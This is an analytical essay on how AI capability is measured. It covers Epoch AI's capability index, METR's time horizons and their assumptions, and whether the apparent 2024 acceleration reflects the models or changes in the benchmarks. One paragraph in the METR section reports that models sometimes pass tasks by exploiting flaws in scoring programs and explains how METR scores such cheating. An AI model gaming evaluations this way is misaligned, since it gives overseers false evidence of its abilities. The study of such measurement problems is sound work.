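Every prediction is the same as before, so no set of benchmark results could favour C over C′.

The new formula need not be more complicated than the old one. If we choose S = e^C and T = e^D, it becomes

score = S^α / (S^α + T^α).

With α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and C is the logarithm of strength, S. A frontier that rises steadily by 0.55 units a year on C grows by 73% a year on S, so the same progress is linear on C and exponential on S.

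When Ho and colleagues added results from before 2023, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The second jump was about 1.6 times as large as the first, yet many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. They suggest two explanations for this mismatch: OpenAI released more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the final step seem smaller, and data on the oldest models are sparse. Another possible explanation is that the scale has the wrong spacing.

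| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| e^C | 2.7 | 5.1 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| 1 − e^(−C) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

On the third scale, GPT-5 is the smaller advance, as many people felt. People's impressions are not a reliable measure of capability, but if equal intervals are supposed to represent equally impressive advances, these impressions are evidence against C. C's fit to the benchmark scores doesn't weaken that evidence, because all three scales predict the same scores.

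Two requirements determine C. The score must depend on capability *minus* difficulty, and the curve must have the same logistic shape on every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. The first requirement is a convention, like the choice between adding and multiplying in conjoint measurement. The second is partly an empirical claim, because some benchmarks might not fit that shape. The mixed benchmark above shows that the shape depends on which questions the designers chose, so there is little reason to expect it to be the same across benchmarks.

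### Keeping only the order

Robert Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, developed a version of IRT in 1971 that lets each item have its own curve, as long as success never becomes less likely as ability rises. Mokken scaling also assumes that a single ability explains the results. Because the curves can otherwise have any shape, only the order of the test-takers is meaningful.

Researchers can still test whether such an order exists. Suppose 80 of 100 AI models solve an easy task and 40 solve a hard one. If the tasks were unrelated, we would expect 8 models to solve the hard task but fail the easy one. If only 2 do, Mokken's coefficient H is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that no model breaks the order, and a value of 0 means that models break it as often as they would by chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.3.

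Mokken scaling is more defensible than the ECI as a description of what the results establish, but it only ranks models, so it can't be used to chart the pace of progress. The record on the ECI rose by 6 points from o1-mini to o1, and by less than half a point from o3 to o3-pro. If we kept only the order, each of these increases would count as one place, and the frontier would seem to speed up whenever companies released updates more often.

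Without a common curve, we may also be unable to rank some models. If Model X beats Model M on one benchmark and M beats Model Y on another, we can still rank X above Y, provided that a single ability explains the results. But if X and Y both beat M on different benchmarks, we can't rank them against each other. Such cases could be common when four-fifths of the possible scores are missing, as in the 2025 dataset. The ECI's formula can rank these pairs because it converts the margin of each win into a distance.

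### How stable the picture is

The choice of formula would matter less if all reasonable choices gave similar charts. In one of several checks that bear on this, Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, randomly dropping some of the benchmarks each time. The frontier's median speed was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different anchor benchmark also changed the estimates very little.

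To test whether companies inflate the results by training for particular benchmarks, they also compared benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

The estimates can also predict results from outside the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating estimated capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining models, the R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test.

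These results make it unlikely that the ECI is just an accident of which benchmarks Epoch AI collected. They are good evidence that models differ along a broad common dimension, although several skill dimensions fit some benchmarks better. They are weaker evidence that the scale's units are equal, because all 100 random selections used the same logistic curve, and changing the anchor only changes the scale's zero point and the size of its unit. The subsets also came from one pool of benchmarks, so they would share any distortion common to the whole pool, including one that could have produced the faster rise since 2024.

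The choice of curve may have little effect on the long-run trend, because each benchmark covers only part of the scale and a different curve mostly moves models within that part. In the example with Models A to D, replacing the logistic curve with a straight line still leaves the four models one unit apart, because the scores on each benchmark lie symmetrically around 50%.

The most recent gains, which people most want to compare with earlier ones, are the most sensitive to the assumed curve. If Model D had scored 95% on the hard benchmark instead of 88%, it would be 1.47 units above Model C on the logistic curve but only 1.18 on the straight line. Results on a still harder benchmark could later settle the distance, but only once both C and D had middling scores on it. Nearly all models usually score close to zero on a new benchmark at first, which leaves the benchmark's slope and difficulty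 uncertain, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

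## Task length as a measure of capability

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the same models it rates. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by timing skilled people. A task that takes them an hour is a one-hour task whether or not any AI model can do it, so METR's unit doesn't depend on the models' results.

### From human times to a horizon

For its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. The rest take between a minute and 30 hours. One task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

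METR then proceeds in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance.
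3. For each model separately, METR fits the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function that the ECI also uses.
4. METR reads off h. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

This is item response theory with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. It differs from the ECI's formula in that the difficulties are known in advance and the slope β belongs to the model instead of the test. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

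horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is ¼, so 27 = 289 · (¼)^(1/β), which gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. With h and β we can calculate the expected success rate at any length:

| Task length | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 1 hour | 4 h 49 min | 8 hours | 30 hours |
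|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 96% | 80% | 71% | 50% | 43% | 26% |

Each doubling of task length cuts a model's odds of success by a third. Because the decline is gradual, the 80% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time) is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but both come from one curve with two parameters, so a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The same curve would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

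### What a horizon doesn't mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

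The people whom METR times are also new to each task. When METR gave outside contractors some real issues from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintain the code. A 12-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new freelancer could do in 12 hours than to what an experienced employee could do in that time.

Horizons also differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. One of the paper's main authors puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

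Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is too small and biased. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. METR had checked part of this by rating its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that clean tasks inflate the time horizon without distorting its growth, though it covers only tasks that a computer can score.

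### How far the values can move

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, which now has about 230 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon on that suite as about 4.9 hours, close to the original estimate, with a narrower interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

The estimates became uncertain again as models grew more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and Lee explains that the interval is 5 to 66 hours because this left METR without a good upper bound. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

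With so few hard tasks, the result depends heavily on the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, and then tested how much other choices matter. These are some of the results for Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes:

| Change to the data or analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
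| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |

In the top row, giving the model a better record lowers its 50% horizon, which looks paradoxical. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon drops, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over 2 hours.

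The drop when public tasks are removed comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in between none and half. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these problems, and METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

Human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably overestimated, which raises the horizons of the best models. METR stresses that its correction for this is very uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction, because METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. Including them increases the estimated task lengths and raises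 horizons by 28% to 47%.

Cheating can matter just as much. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such attempts, but someone has to decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 eight-hour tasks, 4 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if we count those 4 as passes, 50% if we leave them out, and 40% if we count them as failures. If the model had Opus 4.5's slope, its horizon based on these tasks alone would be 16, 8 or 4 hours, respectively.

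In November 2026, METR replaced the saturated suite with new evaluations, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Results on judgement were weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

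Longer tasks can show where the newest models fail, but timing people on them is expensive. Most of the longer tasks in METR's old suite already had no measured human times. Task length has the advantage that it can be measured with a clock, but this advantage shrinks as METR relies more on estimates.

### Why minutes are a serious candidate

Adding easy tasks to a benchmark changes its scores but hardly affects time horizons. Leaving out all tasks that take only seconds changes METR's results by less than 10%. A horizon also has a practical meaning that an index score lacks, since an employer has some idea of what a four-hour job involves.

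METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This also removes some of the freedom that the ECI's formula leaves to stretch the scale, because a stretched scale would no longer be in minutes. Human time is clearly related to how difficult tasks are for models. In the original paper, models' average success fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 80% of the variation.

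An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor is harmless. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should on every task, all horizons would double, and only the unit would change. ErnestScribbler finds that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An error that varies with the length of the task would change the spacing. If METR's best programmers tended to take the longest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short and the top of the axis would be compressed. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule this out without more data from METR. The ratio between two task lengths also depends partly on whether we time contractors or maintainers. Maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster, so two tasks that take contractors equally long could differ by a factor of 3.6 for maintainers. If maintainers were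 always ten times faster, switching to their times would only change the unit.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that the exponential shape is nearly automatic, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task than its predecessor is almost bound to continue the straight line on a logarithmic axis. The objection has some merit. Gregory Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of the total score on METR's suite. The spread of tasks would lead us to expect this, since 1 second to 30 hours is nearly 17 doublings, and a suite that covered them evenly would have about 6% of its tasks in each. With that spread, a steady rise in the score produces an exponential rise in the horizon.

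But this doesn't make the trend automatic, because the method doesn't force the score to rise steadily. If horizons had grown by an hour every year, the score would have risen quickly at first and then more slowly. The objection explains why solving one more task multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes, but not how quickly models came to solve more tasks.

### Is every minute worth the same?

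We can rewrite METR's formula without logarithms:

odds of success = (h/t)^β.

When β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for a contest between a model of strength h and a task of strength t. A chart in hours therefore shows something like strength, while the ECI shows something like the logarithm of strength. This difference explains much of the contrast between the two charts. We still have to choose between the two scales, as we do in chess between strength and Elo ratings.

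Lewis argues that strength is the wrong choice for capability. On METR's current suite, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If every minute represents the same amount of capability, the 426-minute step to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about three months after Opus 4.5, would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Choosing a different zero or unit wouldn't change that comparison.

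This comparison is sensitive to the choice of tasks and success rate. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is only about 2 hours 20 minutes above Opus 4.5's 293 minutes. At 80% success, Lewis calculates that the step between them is only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the argument holds for any pair of models where the horizon more than doubles. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November. Measured in minutes, AI would have advanced further in those seven months than in its entire history up to o3.

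Someone could accept that conclusion because, as Lewis acknowledges, our impressions might follow the logarithm of real capability, just as our sense of brightness roughly follows the logarithm of the light's intensity. His comparison shows that treating minutes as equal units conflicts with ordinary judgement, but it can't show that ordinary judgement is right. To show that, we would need a reason to think that going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task is the same increase in capability as going from eight hours to sixteen.

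### Difficulty and human time

Lewis proposes such a reason. Perhaps the time a person needs grows exponentially with how difficult the task is for them:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability).

An adult recalls 7 × 8 at once, while a child who hasn't learned the tables has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can do in an hour. We wouldn't normally say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, a steady increase in the difficulty that AI can handle would produce exponentially growing time horizons, and the exponential growth would come from how people work rather than from how AI improves.

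Research on test-taking offers partial support. In a widely used model that the psychometrician Wim van der Linden published in 2006, the logarithm of a person's time on an item equals the item's "time intensity" minus the person's speed, plus a normally distributed random error. Times then follow a lognormal distribution, and a person who typically takes half as long as someone else on one item typically takes half as long on every item. METR's data look similar, since its human times fit reasonably well with a model in which errors multiply the true task length.

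Van der Linden treated speed as separate from ability, and time intensity as separate from difficulty. Typing out a long document takes hours but is easy, while most people may fail to solve a short riddle. A lognormal distribution is good evidence that human times vary by multiples, but it doesn't show that every doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to AI models' successes and failures on several benchmarks, without using any human times, and then compared the fitted difficulties of METR's tasks with how long people took. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges not used in the calibration, 92%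 of the predicted human times were between half and twice the actual ones, although the R² was only 0.45.

This is good evidence that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time they take people increases. It doesn't show which of the two scales has equal units, because the logistic curve had already put difficulty on a logarithmic scale. If we convert each difficulty b to a strength, e^b, human time is proportional to strength to the power of 0.82. Minutes then fit strength about as closely as the logarithm of minutes fits difficulty.

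Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the straight line. They assume that capability grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises steadily over time. METR found that the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily, so the two should be proportional. Lewis couldn't use this argument, because it assumes the exponential growth that is in dispute. The fit between difficulty and human time is more useful, because it could have failed whatever the trend over time.

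### Labour is paid by the hour

Even if difficulty rises with the logarithm of time, we might care more about the time. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a 12-hour job costs about four times as much as a 3-hour one. If capability means how much paid work a system can replace, minutes are the natural unit and the exponential trend is the real finding. METR's author describes the horizon in these terms, as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

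Lewis has some sympathy for this view, but he points out that if a pupil's mathematical ability also grows in proportion to the length of the problems they can solve, a five-year-old and a mathematician are many orders of magnitude apart. An AI system could then be a thousand times better than an average expert and still be far below the best ones. To illustrate this, he asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

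Task length is also a doubtful measure of how much work AI replaces. A METR author warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because failures on longer tasks are more complex and take more human effort to fix. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it.

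The value of a longer horizon also depends on how much work there is at each task length. Suppose people spend as many paid hours on tasks of 1 to 2 hours as on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, 4 to 8 hours and so on. Each doubling of the horizon then adds the same amount of work that AI can do, so equal steps in the logarithm of the horizon have equal economic value. If most paid hours instead go into projects that last for months, the later doublings are worth much more than the earlier ones.

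Internal data from OpenAI show that AI agents' time horizons on test tasks can differ greatly from those on real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic axis, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

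He is right about the level, since 2 hours is far below a working week, even if differences in how OpenAI and METR estimate task length and judge success explain some of the gap. The OpenAI and METR results conflict less on growth. On this rough calculation, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks increased about 2.6 times in seven months, which is also rapid growth when measured in minutes.

### Half-lives

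In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why AI agents fail on long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time that the task contains. Its chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

p = 2^(−t/h),

where the time horizon h is the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate.

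If the hazard is constant, success falls to 80% at 0.32 times the half-life, so any agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times shorter. Actual success rates therefore fall more steeply on short tasks and more gradually on long ones than a constant hazard implies.

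METR also tried a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to fall as a task goes on. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did. A falling hazard might mean agents make most of their fatal mistakes early, but it could also come from mixing different kinds of task. If an agent has a long half-life on tasks that suit it and a short one on the rest, its average success rate drops quickly at first and then slowly as tasks get longer, even if the hazard is constant within each task. GPT-5 always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves others, which fits this second explanation.

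Although the half-life model is only an approximation, it shows how a small improvement can greatly lengthen the horizon. Suppose a task consists of equal steps and one mistake fails the whole task, just as one wrong token makes an exact-match answer wrong. If each step succeeds with probability q, the 50% horizon is the number of steps n at which qⁿ = 0.5, which is ln 0.5 / ln q.

| Success per step | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% | 99.875% |
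|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon in steps | 69 | 138 | 277 | 554 |

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If each column is a year, per-step reliability rises by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points, so progress appears to be slowing, as on Axis C. Over the same years the horizon grows by 69, 139 and 277 steps, as on Axis B. The logarithm of the horizon rises steadily, as on Axis A.

A mistake makes an attempt fail only if the agent doesn't notice and fix it. In METR's sample of failed attempts, 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures involved getting stuck repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of o1's 32, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. An agent can therefore lengthen its time horizon by recovering from more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

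The half-life model also explains why some people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. METR's author mentions a good argument that a system with fully general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. In the model, an agent's horizon becomes infinite once it can repair every mistake it makes. If its steps already succeed 99.9% of the time, it only has to improve by a tenth of a percentage point to get there, but the gain in its time horizon would be infinite.

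## When the measuring instrument changes along with the models

Progress at the frontier appears to have sped up in 2024 on both the ECI and METR's time horizons. In the same period, designers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. The apparent acceleration could therefore come from the models, the tests, or both.

### The bend of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the frontier models, joined at the date that best fit the data, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. With the sparse results from before 2023 included, the speed-up was about 1.7 times and began in mid-2024.

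Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar result for the ECI, which rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also finds that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. METR's original paper had suggested a larger change, with horizons growing 75% faster as their doubling time fell from seven months to four.

Ho and colleagues used METR's data to fit a formula that estimates a model's time horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability. By that formula, their two slopes correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's seven and four. Because the formula was fitted to METR's data, the match shows only that the two measures move together, which they would also do if the same distortion affected both.

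Epoch AI compared four metrics in April 2026 and found that three had sped up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics problems. For these three, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later results best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth metric, WeirdML, allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, perhaps because companies haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

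Epoch AI warns that the three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier for companies to train models on them. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

The timing also doesn't fully match the release of reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster METR trend in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September, and several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. Either something else had already sped up progress, or the estimated date is wrong, which is quite possible because Epoch AI dates the change in the same series to October.

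### How often would we see a bend by chance?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten simulated years. Model capability and benchmark difficulty rose together at a steady rate until capability began rising twice as fast. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted two lines, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

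With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The method also raised many false alarms. When capability grew steadily throughout, it flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If the pace doubled in 25 of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 28 false alarms in the other 75, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

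We have more than one alarm for 2024, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But we can't use the simulations to estimate how often a change in the tests would cause a false alarm, because each simulated model had a single capability and the benchmarks became harder at a constant rate without shifting towards different skills.

### How a join bends a straight line

Suppose models gain one unit of ability every year. An easy test covers the first three years and a hard test covers the last three. The hard test has twice the discrimination, so each unit of ability raises the log-odds of success by ½ on the easy test and by 1 on the hard one.

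| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score on easy test | 38% | 50% | 62% | | |
| Score on hard test | | | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Estimate with equal slopes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An analyst who assumes that both tests have a slope of 1 will treat any change in log-odds as an equal change in ability. On that assumption, the easy test shows gains of 0.5 a year and the hard test shows gains of 1. The Year 3 model was tested on both, so the analyst can join the two series there. The joined line becomes twice as steep at Year 3, although the models improved steadily.

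The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark to avoid this error. In the example, that would work if the Year 4 model had also been run on the easy test. It would have scored 73%, half a logit above the Year 3 model, compared with a full logit above it on the hard test. The analyst could then infer that the hard test is twice as steep. When only the Year 3 model has been run on both tests, any slope for the hard test fits the data equally well.

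The ECI is somewhere in between, with some overlap between old and new benchmarks but many gaps. Gregory Lewis, who thinks changes in the tests may explain the 2024 bend, examined the fitted slopes and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones on average. When he removed the penalty that keeps the slopes small, the ratio rose to about 2.

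These two ratios give a rough estimate of the error. If the new benchmarks are twice as steep but the method treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates gains on them by a third. Steady progress would then appear to speed up by a factor of 1.33, well below the 1.95 that Ho and colleagues found. The true error could be smaller, because the penalty is meant to limit unreliable slopes and the higher ratio may itself be too high.

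### Reasoning tests for reasoning models

Lewis's main explanation for the ECI, which doesn't depend on the penalty, is that new benchmarks may have turned the axis so that it gives more weight to reasoning. Around the time reasoning models arrived, designers released many benchmarks of the kind those models are good at. Models that gained mainly in reasoning would then climb faster on the ECI, even if their average gain across all skills was the same as before. Lewis also found that the new benchmarks appear steeper, which such a turn would cause.

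A changed mix of tasks can do this. Suppose, for example, that knowledge and reasoning each improve by 1 unit a year until 2024, and that afterwards knowledge improves by 0.5 units a year and reasoning by 1.5.

| Tasks after 2024 | Gain per year before | Gain per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Half knowledge, half reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| 80% reasoning | 1 | 1.3 |
| 80% knowledge | 1 | 0.7 |

The models are the same in all three rows, yet progress is steady in the first, accelerates in the second and slows in the third. In this example, progress in reasoning really did speed up by half. But whether progress in AI as a whole sped up depends on how much each skill should count, and the benchmark designers made that choice without meaning to.

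In METR's test suite, Lewis points to the boundary between the single-step tasks, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), and the longer ones, most of which come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). SWAA makes up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and the best models' total score starts rising faster at about 25%, close to that boundary.

He also gives a reason why HCAST should discriminate more sharply. If a long task is a chain of short steps, a small improvement in each step adds up. Suppose a model's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 97%. Its success rate on chains of 20 steps then rises from 36% to 54%. In log-odds, the gain is 0.53 on single steps and 0.76 on the chains, about 1.4 times as much. The ratio is larger for chains that nearly always fail and approaches 1 for chains that nearly always succeed.

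A difference in discrimination could also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls if we count all its attempts at short tasks as successes, since METR fits one curve to both sets of tasks. In its original paper, METR found a steeper trend when it used only HCAST.

### What would tell the two explanations apart?

If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizons are not independent evidence of an acceleration, because both moved from simpler tests to tests of reasoning at about the same time. The observations so far fit his account and the alternative to different degrees.

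| Observation | If the models sped up | If the tests caused the bend |
|---|---|---|
| The ECI and METR's horizons both bend | expected | possible, since both changed their tasks |
| WeirdML doesn't bend | needs a further reason, such as its unusual rules | expected, since it is a single benchmark |
| Newer benchmarks have steeper slopes | no particular reason to expect it | expected |
| Some models without reasoning lie on the faster METR line | suggests an earlier cause | expected from a join |
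| Models without reasoning improve more slowly on the ECI | expected | expected from a turned axis, but not from a join alone |

The last two rows show that Lewis's two mechanisms would have different effects. A join affects any model that passes through that part of the scale, whereas a turned axis favours models that are good at what the new tests measure. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models follow their own, steeper line therefore supports either a real speed-up or a turned axis.

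The timing also counts against the join in METR's suite as the cause of the bend. The conversion formula from Ho and colleagues gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and no SWAA task takes people longer than 30 seconds. If the join caused the bend, we would expect the trend to steepen around then, about a year earlier than it did. Models would have kept failing some short tasks for a while, which might delay the effect, but probably not by a year. Leaving out the tasks that take only seconds also hardly changes METR's results. The join probably matters most for the oldest models, which failed nearly everything except those short tasks and which determine how slow the early trend looks.

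Researchers could separate the explanations more clearly by looking at developers who trail the frontier by a year. If the join is responsible, these developers' progress should speed up at the same score as the frontier's did, but a year later. If a new training method is responsible, their progress should speed up when they adopt it, whatever their models' score at that point.

Researchers could also run older models on the new benchmarks and newer models on the old ones, wherever both would get middling scores. This would improve the estimates of the slopes and show whether the bend appears when the tasks stay the same.

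On present evidence, the bend is probably at least partly real. All of these observations fit a real speed-up in reasoning that the choice of tests made look larger and more general than it was.

### One axis or several

The axis can turn only because models differ in more than one way. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability score overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores, the larger of which was close to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude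 models.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 open models to six benchmarks. They preferred one in which a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly depend on a general ability, g, and a separate ability specific to the benchmark.

The general ability rose consistently with the logarithm of model size. The slope had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean it never varied. A similar but not identical measure gave 0.53 for the raw scores. This supports using one main axis, although the evidence concerns model size, not progress over time.

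But the specific abilities could move in opposite directions. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following, and tended to do worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. A leaderboard that replaced IFEval with MuSR could therefore show the same tuning as a loss instead of a gain.

The highest ranks were the least stable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by g, only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard was still in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Charts of frontier progress use only the best models of their time, so they depend on the part of the ranking that is most sensitive to the choice of tests.

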